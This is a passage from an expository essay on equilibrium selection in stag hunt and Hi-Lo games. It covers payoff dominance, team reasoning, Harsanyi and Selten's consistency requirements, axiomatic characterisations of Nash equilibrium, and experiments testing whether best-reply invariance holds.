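Many people continue to find payoff dominance convincing because of a simpler game, which Thomas Schelling introduced in 1960 and the economist Michael Bacharach later named Hi-Lo:

| | Hi | Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Hi** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lo** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The outcome that gives the players 2 each and the one that gives them 1 each are both equilibria. Aumann and Sorin (1989) remark that nothing seems more obvious than that rational players should aim for 2 each. But a player should choose Hi only if the other is more than 1/3 likely to choose it, and the same is true for the other player. Gold and Colman argue that the usual assumptions of game theory can't resolve this circularity, even when everyone knows that everyone is rational.

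One argument for Hi treats the other player's two choices as equally likely, which makes Hi worth 1 and Lo worth 1/2. Gold and Colman object that the other player doesn't choose at random. If the argument is sound, the other player will follow it too and choose Hi for certain, which contradicts the assumption of even odds. One could reply that the even odds are only a starting point, to be revised in the way the tracing procedure revises initial expectations. That reply requires a justification for the starting point, and it also undermines payoff dominance in G. If a hunter there starts from even odds, A is worth 2 and B is worth 2.5, so the same reasoning leads to B.

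Risk dominance also selects Hi. The deviation losses are 2 for each player at Hi and 1 for each at Lo, so their products are 4 and 1. More generally, both criteria select Hi whenever the players get R for matching on Hi, P for matching on Lo and nothing otherwise, with R > P > 0. The game therefore gives us no reason to prefer payoff dominance to risk dominance.

If we accept best-reply invariance, Hi-Lo even supports hunting hares in G. In the shared-payoff version of G from the earlier sections, each player gets 1 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. This is Hi-Lo with B as Hi. If Hi is the right choice in Hi-Lo, and payoff terms that depend only on the opponent's choice are irrelevant, then B is the right choice in G.

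Other proposed explanations of why people choose Hi also give different predictions for G. In one, a player assumes that the other player chooses at random. In another, which Colman and Bacharach called Stackelberg reasoning, a player chooses as though the other player would foresee the choice and best reply to it. In G, such a player compares 4 from A with 2 from B, and so chooses A.

| Approach | Hi-Lo | G | G′ |
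|---|---|---|---|
| Risk dominance | Hi | B | B |
| Assume the other chooses at random | Hi | B | B |
| Payoff dominance | Hi | A | B |
| Stackelberg reasoning | Hi | A | B |

All four approaches add something to the assumption that players are rational and know each other to be rational. Without some such addition, we can't explain even the easy choice in Hi-Lo. But we have to look at games like G to decide which addition to make.

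### Team reasoning

The best-developed defence of choosing the better equilibrium in G is team reasoning, of which Bacharach and Robert Sugden proposed different versions. A team reasoner asks which pair of choices would be best for the group and then does their part in it, whereas an individual reasoner asks what to do given what they expect the other player to do. In Hi-Lo, the best pair is for both to choose Hi. In G it is for both to play A, because no other outcome gives either hunter as much as 4. In G′ it is for both to play B.

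This could explain why opponent-dependent terms should affect the solution. The sponsor's payment is irrelevant to a hunter who takes the other's choice as given. But two hunters who think of themselves as a team choose their actions together, so they compare both playing A with both playing B. The payment in G′ affects that comparison because it is made when both play B and not when both play A.

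It isn't enough for the players to care about each other. Gold and Colman consider players who maximise

λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,

where xᵢ is the player's own payoff, xⱼ is the other's, and λ is the weight on the player's own payoff. In Hi-Lo, the two payoffs are always equal, so the table is the same for every λ. In G with λ = 1/2, each hunter values the outcome at 4 if both play A, 2 if both play B, and 1.5 if they choose differently. A hunter now needs to think the other only 1/6 likely to play A, instead of 2/3, before playing it. This makes A risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant, but both playing B is still an equilibrium. Concern for each other has made cooperation less risky, and the hunters still have to predict each other's choices.

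Bacharach allowed for the possibility that only some players reason as a team. Suppose each hunter in G does so with probability ω, that the others play B, and that the team's aim is the largest total payoff. If the team reasoners play A, the expected total is

8ω² + 6ω(1 − ω) + 4(1 − ω)²,

compared with 4 if everyone plays B. The first is larger when ω > 1/3. So if ω is 1/2, a team reasoner plays A, although this gives them an expected payoff of 2 and they could get 2.5 by playing B. Bacharach accepted that team reasoners might do worse individually than they could have done. Ranking outcomes by their total also depends on the scale of each player's payoffs, which payoff dominance does not.

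Sugden's version doesn't require anyone to accept such a loss. A player reasons as part of a team only if assured that the others will too, and only if everyone benefits. In his later work, Sugden measures the benefit against the highest payoff that each player can guarantee alone, and a convention that gives everyone more than this can be acceptable even if a better one exists. In Hi-Lo, a player can guarantee an expected payoff of 2/3 by choosing Hi with probability 1/3. Both choosing Lo gives each player 1, so it passes the test. Gold and Colman note that this version no longer singles out the payoff-dominant outcome. In G, however, a hunter can guarantee 2 by playing B, so both playing B gives them no benefit and fails the test.

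### Objections to team reasoning

Critics can ask why a rational person should reason as part of a team. The philosopher Susan Hurley suggested that an individual can recognise that a group would bring about outcomes the individual prefers to any they could achieve alone. That gives each hunter a reason to want the team to exist, but not a reason to act as a member when the other may not, because a hunter who acts as a member alone gets 0 in G.

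Gold and Colman doubt that any purely instrumental argument could do better. Instrumental rationality means achieving given goals, and goals belong to an agent. To judge whether it is better to reason as an individual or as a team, we need to know whose goals to use, which is what we were trying to decide. One could appeal to morality instead, but this would make team reasoning a theory of what people morally ought to do. Gold and Colman therefore defend a conditional claim, that playing A is rational for people who identify with the group. Bacharach thought that games with one outcome that is best for everyone tend to make people identify this way, but he offered this as a hypothesis about psychology.

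Team reasoning can also lead players away from equilibrium. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the team aims for the largest total, both should cooperate, although each would gain by defecting. Under Bacharach's theory, it can even be right to cooperate with someone who is certain to defect, since the total is then 5 instead of 2.

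Sugden discusses a related difficulty for an approach derived from Kant, in which players ask what rule they would want everyone to follow. In G they would want everyone to play A, but in the prisoner's dilemma they would want everyone to cooperate, and Sugden observes that this reasoning threatens to undermine game theory. A defender of payoff dominance can let the team choose only among equilibria. Players would then have to trust each other, but no one would have to pass up a gain if that trust turned out to be justified. This restriction gives the right answer for a selection rule, but it does not follow from the idea of a team.

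It may also be unclear which players form the team. Van Damme gives a three-player example, which also works if all three choose simultaneously. If the third player stays out, everyone gets 1. If the third player joins, the payoffs depend on whether the other two choose A or B. If both choose A, all three players get 2. If both choose B, they get 3 each and the third player gets nothing. If they choose differently, no one gets anything.

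In one equilibrium, the third player joins, the others choose A, and each player gets 2. This payoff-dominates the equilibrium in which the third player stays out because the others would choose B. But if the first two players can trust each other to do what is best for the two of them, they will choose B, and a third player who foresees this will stay out, leaving everyone with 1. Harsanyi and Selten recognised this tension between what is best for the whole group and what is best for some of its members. Van Damme prefers to include any opportunities to communicate and cooperate in the description of the game and to leave them out of the solution concept.

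### Deriving payoff dominance from communication

Luca Anderlini took that approach in *Communication, Computability, and Common Interest Games* (1999). He considered two-player games in which one outcome gives both players more than any other, a class that includes Hi-Lo, G and G′. Before choosing, the players can exchange one round of messages that don't affect payoffs, and they can use only strategies that a computer program could carry out. Anderlini also added small disturbances to these strategies, limited to those a program could generate. Under these conditions, the only equilibrium payoffs that survive are those of the best outcome, so the hunters get 4 each in G and 5 each in G′.

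Anderlini's result needs the disturbances as well as the restriction to computer programs, because "Ignore every message and play B" is a very simple program, and two hunters who both use it are in equilibrium. Whether the result answers Aumann therefore depends on whether the disturbances Anderlini assumes are reasonable. The result also covers only players who can talk. For two hunters who have to choose in silence, payoff dominance remains an assumption about what rational players expect of each other.

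## Consistency between a game and its parts

Harsanyi and Selten required the solution of a long game to agree with the solutions of its parts. If two hunters exchange messages before playing G, they still have to play G after every possible exchange. A theory that meets the requirement and always solves G in the same way must therefore recommend the same choices whatever the hunters have said, so talking can't help them. Payoff dominance conflicts with this requirement too.

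### Subgames

A subgame consists of everything that can happen in a longer game from a point where every player knows what has happened so far. Subgame consistency requires the part of the whole game's solution that covers a subgame to match the solution of that subgame on its own. Truncation consistency requires the rest of the solution to stay the same when a subgame is replaced by the payoffs from its solution.

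For an example, suppose the row player can either take a payment of 2, leaving the column player with nothing, or decline it and play the Battle of the Sexes:

| | Concert | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

If the rule ignores names, this table has a symmetric solution worth 3/4 to each player when played alone. Subgame consistency requires the same solution after the row player has declined the payment. Truncation consistency then lets us replace the table with payoffs of 3/4 each, so the row player takes the payment of 2.

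Both requirements come from the assumption of endogenous expectations. If declining the 2 led both players to expect the concert, the same table would have one solution here and another when played alone, and context would determine which. Truncation consistency also requires that players who know how a subgame would end value it at exactly its solution payoffs.

Harsanyi and Selten regard a player at different decision points as separate agents who share the same payoffs but choose independently. In their theory, when a player turns down 2 and then has to choose between the concert and the football, the column player has to treat the refusal as a slip, even though it may still seem to reveal something. A slip by the first agent is no evidence about what the second will do.

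### Cells

When players choose simultaneously, there may be no subgames, but some groups of players may still have a game of their own within the larger one. Harsanyi and Selten call such a group a cell. Let s stand for the strategies of the group's members and t for those of the outsiders, and let t₀ be the case in which every outsider chooses all their actions with equal probability. The group is a cell if, for every member i and every t, there are numbers αᵢ(t) > 0 and βᵢ(t) such that

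uᵢ(s, t) = αᵢ(t)uᵢ(s, t₀) + βᵢ(t) for all s.

Outsiders can therefore change the members' payoffs only by a positive linear transformation. Strictly speaking, the members are agents rather than players, so a cell can contain one of a player's decisions without the others.

Cell consistency says how to solve a game g that contains a cell. Let g₁ be the game among the members when the outsiders play t₀, and let g₂ be the game among the outsiders when the members play the solution of g₁. If f is the selection rule, then

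f(g) = (f(g₁), f(g₂)).

The first part corresponds to subgame consistency and the second to truncation consistency. We could have used any other t instead of t₀ to define g₁, because the members would have the same game on a different scale, and the rule doesn't depend on scale.

Suppose the row player in the example declines the payment with probability e. If the Battle of the Sexes gives the players u₁ and u₂, their expected payoffs are eu₁ + 2(1 − e) and eu₂. Changing e from 1/2 to some other value multiplies both players' expected payoffs by 2e, then adds 2 − 4e to the row player's. The two agents who choose between the concert and the football therefore form a cell, as long as e is above zero. If e were zero, nothing they did would affect anyone's payoff. Harsanyi and Selten avoid this by assuming that players make occasional mistakes, so play reaches every subgame with positive probability.

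The definition of a cell requires more than unchanged best replies. Suppose the sponsor who turned G into G′ is a third player who decides whether to pay. This decision never affects the hunters' best replies, but G′ is not a positive linear transformation of G, so the hunters are not a cell. The theory can therefore select different equilibria for them depending on how likely the sponsor is to pay.

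### The solution procedure

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure begins by perturbing the game so that every agent chooses each action by mistake with a small probability ε, whatever they intend. If ε is 0.01 in G, a hunter who intends to play A plays B one time in a hundred. The theorist solves the perturbed game, then takes the limit of its solutions as ε goes to zero.

The second step is to divide the perturbed game into its smallest cells, solve each separately, and use cell consistency to solve the rest. G has no smaller cells, so the remaining steps apply to the whole game.

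The third step removes inferior actions. An action is inferior if another action is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to others too. It also replaces each group of equivalent actions with an even mixture of them. If the reduced game now contains smaller cells, the theorist returns to the second step. Neither action in G is inferior, since each is a best reply to some beliefs to which the other is not.

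In the fourth step, the theorist lists the candidates by finding the smallest sets of strategies that each contain every best reply to beliefs confined to that set. For each set, the tracing procedure starts from an even mixture over the set and finds one candidate. A strict equilibrium is such a set by itself. The candidates in G are therefore the equilibrium in which both play A and the one in which both play B, and the mixed equilibrium is not a candidate.

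The last step compares the candidates by payoff dominance and then, if that doesn't decide between them, by risk dominance. With ε at 0.01, the candidates in G give each hunter about 3.95 and 1.99, so the procedure selects A.

G and G′ give the same results at every step before the payoff comparison. Their best replies after the perturbation are the same, neither game has inferior actions, and both have the same two candidates. The payoff comparison then breaks best-reply invariance by selecting a different equilibrium in each game.

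In *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories*, van Damme (1990) shows with several examples that the perturbation can affect the solution even when the mistakes become vanishingly rare. The following game has the same features as one of them.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X** | −1, −1 | −1, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Y** | 2, −1 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Z** | 0, −1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

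X is worse than Y whatever the other player does, so we can cross it out. Z is then at least as good as Y against everything that remains, and better against Z. If we cross out Y too, both players are left with Z and get 1 each.

Harsanyi and Selten's procedure selects Y instead. A player who intends Y chooses X by mistake with probability ε, and Z with the same probability. Y earns 2 more than Z against X and 1 less against Z, so against a player who intends Y, its expected payoff is higher than Z's by 2ε − ε = ε. Y is therefore a strict equilibrium of the perturbed game. It gives each player nearly 2 and payoff-dominates Z. But with ε at 0.01, a player should choose Y only if almost 99 per cent sure that the other intends it, and the required confidence approaches certainty as ε shrinks.

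Risk dominance would select Z in this game. However, van Damme gives another example in which the procedure departs from the elimination of dominated strategies even without payoff comparisons. Three candidates risk-dominate one another in a cycle, and the rule for breaking the cycle weights them equally, although one of the three comparisons is close and the other two are overwhelming.

### Payoff dominance conflicts with consistency

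The order of the steps matters most when a group's best equilibrium depends on some of its members passing up a better one of their own. In van Damme's three-player game from the previous section, let the third player move first. If this player stops, everyone gets 1. Otherwise players 1 and 2 choose between A and B, with these payoffs for the three players:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
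| **B** | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 0 |

The third player stops in every equilibrium except the one worth 2 to each player. They stop even if the first two would play their mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses A with probability 3/5, because continuing is then worth only 2 × 9/25 = 0.72. The equilibrium worth 2 to each player therefore payoff-dominates all the others, and a rule that satisfies payoff dominance must select it.

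Subgame consistency then requires A to be the solution of the subgame. But only players 1 and 2 have a choice there, and both get 3 from B and 2 from A, so payoff dominance requires B. No selection rule that covers these two games can satisfy both requirements.

The proof assumes that we ignore the third player's payoff in the subgame, since this player has nothing left to decide. If we counted it, neither equilibrium would payoff-dominate the other, because the third player prefers A. A rule could then select A in both games without contradiction. Harsanyi and Selten's rule would instead use risk dominance, which selects B because players 1 and 2 each lose 3 by leaving the equilibrium at B and only 2 by leaving the one at A.

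Their procedure avoids the contradiction by giving consistency priority. It identifies cells before comparing payoffs, and players 1 and 2 form a cell. The solution of that cell's game is B, so the third player would get 1 from stopping and 0 from continuing. The third player therefore stops, and everyone gets 1. No later step restores the equilibrium that gives each player 2. The result is the same if all three choose simultaneously, because in the perturbed game the third player's choice still changes the others' payoffs only by a positive linear transformation.

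Harsanyi and Selten's theory therefore satisfies payoff dominance only within parts of a game that can't be divided further. This restriction is easier to defend than it may seem, because the same trust that supports payoff dominance would lead players 1 and 2 to choose B.

Giving up payoff dominance avoids both this contradiction and the one with best-reply invariance. In this game, risk dominance also selects B in the subgame, and the third player stops. All three players still do worse than they could, but the selection rule no longer requires the equilibrium that is better for all of them.

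### Duplicates, mixtures and sets of solutions

Kohlberg and Mertens held instead that a solution should not depend on whether a player is given an extra strategy that only duplicates an existing one or a mixture of several, since the player could already mix strategies by rolling a die. They also wanted solutions to respect backward induction, in which players work out what rational players would do later and choose accordingly.

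These two requirements lead to a different answer in the Battle of the Sexes with a payment of 2. Suppose we list one more option for the row player, which is to roll a die that gives a 3/4 chance of taking the payment and a 1/4 chance of going to the concert. We can place this option in the subgame, alongside the concert and the football:

| | Concert | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
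| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **Die** | 2.25, 0.25 | 1.5, 0 |

The die is better for the row player than the football, whatever the column player does. The column player can therefore rule out the football and does best to go to the concert. The row player then goes there too, getting 3 instead of taking the 2. Since the die added nothing new, the original game must have the same solution.

Forward induction is a simpler argument for the same conclusion. A row player who turns down 2 can't be planning to go to the football, which is worth at most 1, so the column player should expect them at the concert. Harsanyi and Selten's procedure instead gives the row player 2 in the original game and 3 once the die is listed as an option. Adding this redundant option changes their solution because the procedure solves the subgame separately, and the subgame now includes the die.

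If the column player has the payment of 2 instead, the same reasoning leads both players to the football. Subgame consistency would then require the Battle of the Sexes to have two different solutions, the concert because of the first game and the football because of the second. Van Damme concludes that Kohlberg and Mertens's approach must allow both solutions and let the context determine which applies.

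The context can be surprisingly slight. In another of van Damme's examples, the row player can publicly destroy 1 unit of their own payoff before the Battle of the Sexes. Destroying it and then going to the football would leave the row player with at most 0, while keeping it guarantees them 3/4. If the row player destroys the unit, the column player should therefore infer that the row player will go to the concert, which would leave the row player with 3 − 1 = 2. But then the column player should also expect the concert if the row player keeps the unit, since going to the football brings at most 1 and the row player could have had 2 by destroying it. The column player goes to the concert, and the row player gets 3 without destroying anything. In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, the option to destroy the unit makes no difference, because subtracting 1 from all the row player's payoffs is only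 a change of scale.

Even allowing several solutions isn't enough if each is a single equilibrium. Suppose the row player can take 2 or play this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player obviously takes the 2, but we can still ask what the column player would do otherwise. By backward induction, the answer is to choose Left with probability 1/2, as in matching pennies. Now add a die that gives a 1/5 chance of taking the 2 and a 4/5 chance of Up. It pays the row player 1.2 against Left and 0.4 against Right, so it is always better than Up. The row player's remaining options are equally good when the column player chooses Left with probability p, where

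1 − p = 1.2p + 0.4(1 − p),

which gives p = 1/3. Backward induction now recommends 1/3 instead of 1/2, although the die is redundant. No single strategy for the column player fits both descriptions of the game, so a solution has to be a set of equilibria that contains both. By varying the die, van Damme shows that the set must contain every equilibrium of the game. They all have the same outcome, since the row player takes the 2 in each of them.

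Harsanyi and Selten's theory must select one strategy for the column player here, and the selection depends on how we list the row player's strategies. When the game is written as a single table, the row player chooses among taking the 2, Up, and Down. If we list Up twice, a row player who means to take the 2 chooses Up by mistake twice as often as Down, so the column player should choose Right. If we list Down twice instead, the column player should choose Left.

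Kohlberg and Mertens called a set of equilibria stable if every game in which the players' mistakes are made slightly more likely has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. Their definition didn't guarantee backward induction, and Mertens later found a more complicated one that did. In *Axiomatic Justification of Stable Equilibria* (2004), Govindan and Wilson show that two axioms together imply that every set a solution selects includes a stable set. One axiom limits how the solution may change when we add redundant strategies. The other requires that, for every pattern of small mistakes, a selected set contain an equilibrium that backward induction supports under that pattern. In *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025), they derive stable outcomes in games with sequential moves from several axioms, one of which requires that the solution not change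 when we add players whose strategies are irrelevant to the others.

None of this helps the hunters in G, since each of their two strict equilibria is a stable set by itself.

### Fixing some players' choices

Truncation consistency applies to outsiders when a cell plays its solution. Bezalel Peleg and Stef Tijs considered a stronger requirement, which applies to any group of players. If some players are certain to play their parts of a solution, we can treat their choices as fixed, which leaves a smaller game among the others. This consistency requires the others' parts to be a solution of that smaller game.

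Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996), in *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, prove that consistency rules out equilibrium selection when combined with two other requirements. Every game must have at least one solution, and in a one-player game, the solutions must be all the strategies that give the player the highest payoff. The only theory that satisfies all three requirements accepts every Nash equilibrium of every game.

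Half of the proof shows that every solution is a Nash equilibrium. If we fix all but one player's choices in a solution, consistency requires the remaining player's strategy to solve the resulting one-player game. That strategy must therefore give the highest payoff available, so it is a best reply. The same argument applies to every player.

To show that every equilibrium is a solution, Norde and colleagues embed the game in a larger one that has only the equilibrium in question. We can do this for G by adding a gamekeeper, who chooses at the same time as the hunters whether to close the wood. If the wood is open, the hunters' payoffs are those of G. If it is closed, a hunter gets 0 for going after the stag and 1 for going after hares, whatever the other hunter does. The gamekeeper gets 0 for leaving the wood open. For closing it, the gamekeeper gets 1 if at least one hunter goes after the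 stag and −1 if neither does.

If both hunters go after the stag, the gamekeeper closes the wood, and each hunter would rather have gone after hares. If the hunters mix, each must be at least 2/3 likely to go after the stag, or the other would strictly prefer hares. The chance that at least one goes after the stag is then at least 8/9, so the gamekeeper closes the wood for certain and the hunters no longer want to mix. The only equilibrium is for both to go after hares while the wood stays open.

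The larger game must have a solution, and this is the only candidate. If we fix the gamekeeper's choice to leave the wood open, the game that remains is G, so consistency requires hunting hares to be a solution of G. We get the opposite result if we reverse the gamekeeper's interests. Suppose that when the wood is closed, a hunter gets 1 for hunting the stag and 0 for hunting hares, and that the gamekeeper gains 1 from closing it if at least one hunter hunts hares and loses 1 otherwise. Now the only equilibrium is for both to hunt the stag while the wood stays open, so hunting the stag must be a solution of G as well.

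A rule that selects one equilibrium in G has to violate consistency in one of these two games. Harsanyi and Selten's rule violates it in the first, where it selects hares even though it selects the stag in G. This doesn't violate cell consistency, because the hunters are not a cell. Closing the wood changes which action is better for them.

Someone who wants a single answer can question whether a predictable choice should be treated as fixed. In the first game, the hunters know that the wood will be open only because they know that neither of them will go after the stag. If they expected to hunt it, the gamekeeper would have a reason to close the wood. Fixing the gamekeeper's choice removes this obstacle, and it isn't obvious that the hunters should still avoid the stag. Cell consistency is easier to accept because outsiders can't alter a cell's incentives.

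### Tossing a coin between games and merging them

Selection also faces problems when only the players' payoffs change. Under one of Brandl and Brandt's axioms, a solution of both of two games must also solve their average, which is the game players face if they must choose before a coin toss decides which of the two they play. This seems reasonable, since players who would do the same thing however the coin landed shouldn't need to see it first.

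In G, a hunter who goes after hares while the other hunts the stag gets 3. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which hunter would get 5 in this situation and which would get 1. The hunter who would get 5 does better hunting hares whatever the other does, and the other's best reply is to hunt hares too. Both hunting hares is therefore the only equilibrium, whichever way the coin lands. The average of 5 and 1 is 3, so hunters who don't know how the coin landed are playing G. The axiom therefore requires hunting hares to be a solution of G.

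We can also let the coin decide which hunter gets 3 for hunting the stag alone and which loses 3. The hunter who would get 3 now always does better by hunting the stag, and the other hunter's best reply is to join in. Averaged over the coin toss, the payoff for hunting the stag alone is 0, as in G, so hunting the stag must also be a solution of G.

The general proof is similar. Brandl and Brandt show that, for any equilibrium of any game, one can write the game as an average of games in which that equilibrium is the only one, apart from duplicate strategies. They also consider repairing a theory that accepts too few equilibria by adding solutions wherever it violates the coin-toss axiom or the duplicates axiom. If the theory initially accepts at least one equilibrium in every game, the repairs end only when it accepts every equilibrium.

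A rule therefore violates the coin-toss axiom whether it selects A or B in G. If it selects A, the hunters in the first example get 2 each if they see the coin and 4 each if they don't. A believer in payoff dominance may find this acceptable, since seeing the coin tells the hunters that one of them can no longer be trusted to hunt the stag. The axiom rules out this effect because it compares solutions without considering what other equilibria were available.

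Crescenzi (2026), in *A choice-based axiomatization of Nash equilibrium*, keeps the players and their payoffs fixed and varies only the strategies available. Two of the four axioms concern dominance. One requires that if every player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do, those strategies form a solution. The other requires that removing strictly dominated strategies does not change the solutions. Under the third axiom, a solution remains one if we remove strategies that are not part of it. The fourth, merging consistency, requires that a solution of two smaller games also solves the game that combines each player's strategies from both.

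These axioms characterize Nash equilibrium, even in games with infinitely many strategies or no equilibrium. They depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes, so they don't require players to maximise expected payoffs.

To apply the axioms to G, suppose that the column hunter can only hunt hares, while the row hunter can choose. Hares are best for the row hunter, so both hunting hares is a solution. The same is true if only the column hunter can choose. Merging these two games gives G, so both hunting hares must be a solution of G. If we start with games in which one hunter can only hunt the stag, the same argument shows that both hunting the stag is also a solution of G. Crescenzi proves that any theory that accepts only some of the Nash equilibria must violate either merging consistency or the first dominance axiom. A rule that selects a single equilibrium in G must violate merging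 consistency.

This violation is less troubling than it may sound. In each of the smaller games, one hunter has no choice, so the other knows what to expect. In the merged game, both hunters have a choice and neither knows what the other will do. Merging consistency carries the solutions over as if the hunters still knew, but a selection rule is meant for players who don't.

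## Experiments on games with the same best replies

To test whether people's choices satisfy best-reply invariance, an experimenter needs at least two games with the same best replies but different payoffs. If people play the games differently, something other than best replies must be influencing them. Two stag hunts have the same best replies if a player is indifferent between the two actions at the same probability that the other player hunts stag.

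### Three stag hunts with one point of indifference

Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck published a test of this kind in 2001. They had 192 subjects each play one of three stag hunts for 75 rounds, in groups of eight with new random pairs every round. In all three games, A is the better choice only if the other player is more than 80 per cent likely to choose it. The table gives a player's payoffs and the percentage of subjects who chose A.

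| Optimization premium | Both A | A against B | B against A | Both B | A in round 1 | A in round 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 45 | 0 | 42 | 12 | 64% | 44% |
| 25 | 45 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 70% | 25% |
| 50 | 45 | 0 | 35 | 40 | 53% | 5% |

In the first round, the differences between the games were not statistically significant. By the last round, A was almost nine times as common in the first game as in the third.

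The researchers explained this by the optimization premium, which measures how much a player gains by choosing the best reply instead of the other action. In *Coordination in stag hunt games*, Silva (2024) calculates it as the sum of the two deviation losses. In the third game the losses are 10 and 40, so the premium is 50. If the other player chooses A with probability p, the advantage of A over B is 50(p − 0.8), compared with 15(p − 0.8) in the first game.

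The premium makes no difference to players who always choose the best reply, but it does if they learn with some noise. Suppose that 60 per cent of a group currently play A, so that B is better by 3 points in the first game, 5 in the second and 10 in the third. Suppose also that players choose A with probability

1/(1 + e^(−0.2D)),

where D is the advantage of A, which is negative here. In the next round, about 35 per cent choose A in the first game, 27 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third. The groups start out alike, but those with more at stake move to B faster.

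This explanation depends on the scale of the payoffs, which Harsanyi and Selten also thought shouldn't affect a solution, but not on opponent-dependent terms, which cancel out of D. The three games differ in both respects. If we halve all the payoffs in the third game and then add 22.5 to each player's payoff whenever the other plays A, we get the second. We therefore can't tell from the experiment which of these changes made people choose A more often.

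### Separating scale from opponent-dependent payments

Dubois, Willinger and Nguyen Van (2008), in *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games*, proposed a different explanation. They measured how much the payoff from B varies with the other player's choice, and divided this by how much the payoff from A varies. In Battalio's three games, this ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.44 to 0.11 as the premium rises, so B also becomes safer relative to A. Either change could explain why fewer people chose A.

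Dubois and colleagues again used three stag hunts with indifference at 80 per cent. When they lowered the ratio and kept the premium fixed, subjects chose A much less often. When they raised the premium and kept the ratio fixed, the frequencies didn't change, although subjects became more likely to choose best replies and more sensitive to what had happened in earlier rounds.

These two comparisons separate the changes that Battalio and his colleagues had combined. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, list the payoffs of all three games on a common scale, and two of the games are identical, so raising the premium with the ratio fixed only changed the scale. In the other comparison, fixing both the premium and the point of indifference also fixed the deviation losses, so the games could differ only by an opponent-dependent term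 (and perhaps a constant). If we write the first game's payoffs as 45, 0, 42 and 12, in the order of the table above, the other game's are 20, 0, 17 and 12, so each player gets 25 less whenever the opponent plays A. In this experiment, then, the frequencies changed with the opponent-dependent term but not with the scale.

In *Decomposing coordination failure in stag hunt games*, Kendall (2018) planned an experiment with games that the existing measures did not distinguish. Silva reports the results for two of them. The table shows their payoffs after subtracting the lowest payoff in each game from all the others.

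| | Both A | A against B | B against A | Both B | A in round 1 | A in round 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First game** | 14 | 0 | 3 | 13 | 64% | 50% |
| **Second game** | 84 | 0 | 73 | 13 | 81% | 88% |

The second game adds 70 to each player's payoff in the first whenever the other player chooses A. Both games have a premium of 24, a ratio of 0.71 and indifference at about 54 per cent. They are related as G and G′ are, except that the payment doesn't reverse the ranking of the two strict equilibria. A is payoff-dominant and B is risk-dominant in both games, so neither criterion can explain why people chose A more often in the second. However, groups playing the same game also differed a lot. In one of the four sessions with the first game almost everyone ended up choosing B, and in another everyone chose A.

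Both players gain 71 by moving together from B to A in the second game, but only 1 in the first. Silva thinks the size of this gain explains the result. Kendall instead attributes it to what he calls the behavioural component of a game, which measures how much better off a player is, on average, when the other plays A. With the deviation losses fixed, the gain and the behavioural component always rise together, so comparing these two games can't show which explanation is right. In data from ten experiments, Silva finds that the gain helps predict choices and the behavioural component doesn't. On either explanation, people's choices depend on something that best-reply invariance rules out as an influence.

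Aumann's objection to promises applies only to the second game, where a player who intends to play B still wants the other to play A, for a payoff of 73 instead of 13. In the first game, a player who intends to play B prefers that the other play B too. People therefore chose A more often in the game where a promise to play A would have been less informative. They couldn't talk in either game, but the result counts against the idea that people trust each other without talking only when their promises would have been informative.

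A more serious problem is that the experimenter controls money, not utility. If each player values the other's money a tenth as much as their own, A is the better choice in the first game when the other player is more than 53 per cent likely to play it. In the second game, 27 per cent is enough, because playing A also gives the other player an extra 70. Even this slight generosity gives the two games different best replies, so choosing A more often in the second doesn't violate best-reply invariance.

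*Do Nonstrategic Considerations Matter for Behavior in Games* (Garcia-Galocha, Iñarra and Iriberri, 2022) reports an experiment which suggests that more than equilibrium selection is involved. Its 200 subjects played eleven games with three strategies for each player, and learned the results only at the end. One set of three games had the same best replies and only one equilibrium in pure strategies. In the first game, this equilibrium gave the players about 9 and 6. In the last, opponent-dependent terms lowered these payoffs to about 5 and 2, and raised those of another outcome to about 12 and 10. Between the first game and the last, the share of players who chose their equilibrium strategy fell from 90 to 55.5 per cent for row players and from 56.5 to 38 per cent for column players.

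These subjects weren't choosing between two pure equilibria, so the terms must have affected them in some other way. They may have cared about the other player's payoff, or expected that player to aim for the better outcome. Garcia-Galocha and colleagues find that behaviour changes most when the terms change which outcome is efficient. But when they estimated which rules their subjects followed, only 7 per cent seemed to maximise the total payoff, compared with 42 per cent who played the equilibrium, so generosity alone may not explain the results.

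### The size of the basin of attraction

Best replies may have a large influence on what people do, even if they don't determine it. Dal Bó and colleagues measure this influence by the size of A's basin of attraction, which is the highest probability that the other player will choose B at which A is still a best reply. It is 1/3 in G and 0.2 in Battalio's games. A is risk-dominant when its basin is larger than 1/2.

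They first pooled eight earlier experiments with 970 subjects, in which players changed partners and couldn't talk beforehand. By the eighth round, increasing A's basin by 0.1 raised the proportion of subjects choosing A by about 18 percentage points. But in games where the basin was between 0.1 and 0.5, the proportion ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Results also varied widely among the nine treatments, from five experiments, that had a basin of exactly 0.2. This seems to be partly because subjects chose A more often in experiments where the same two people could expect to meet more often.

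Dal Bó and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which subjects played sixteen stag hunts at once, with a new partner in each of fifteen rounds. In every game, both players got 90 if they both chose A and 60 if they both chose B. The payoffs for a mismatch varied between games. The table shows the percentage of subjects who chose A in the last round. Games in which A is risk-dominant are in bold.

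| | A against B pays 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B against A pays 85** | 50 | 21 | 11 | 9 |
| **65** | **84** | 36 | 20 | 10 |
| **45** | **96** | **80** | **40** | 19 |
| **25** | **97** | **96** | **91** | **57** |

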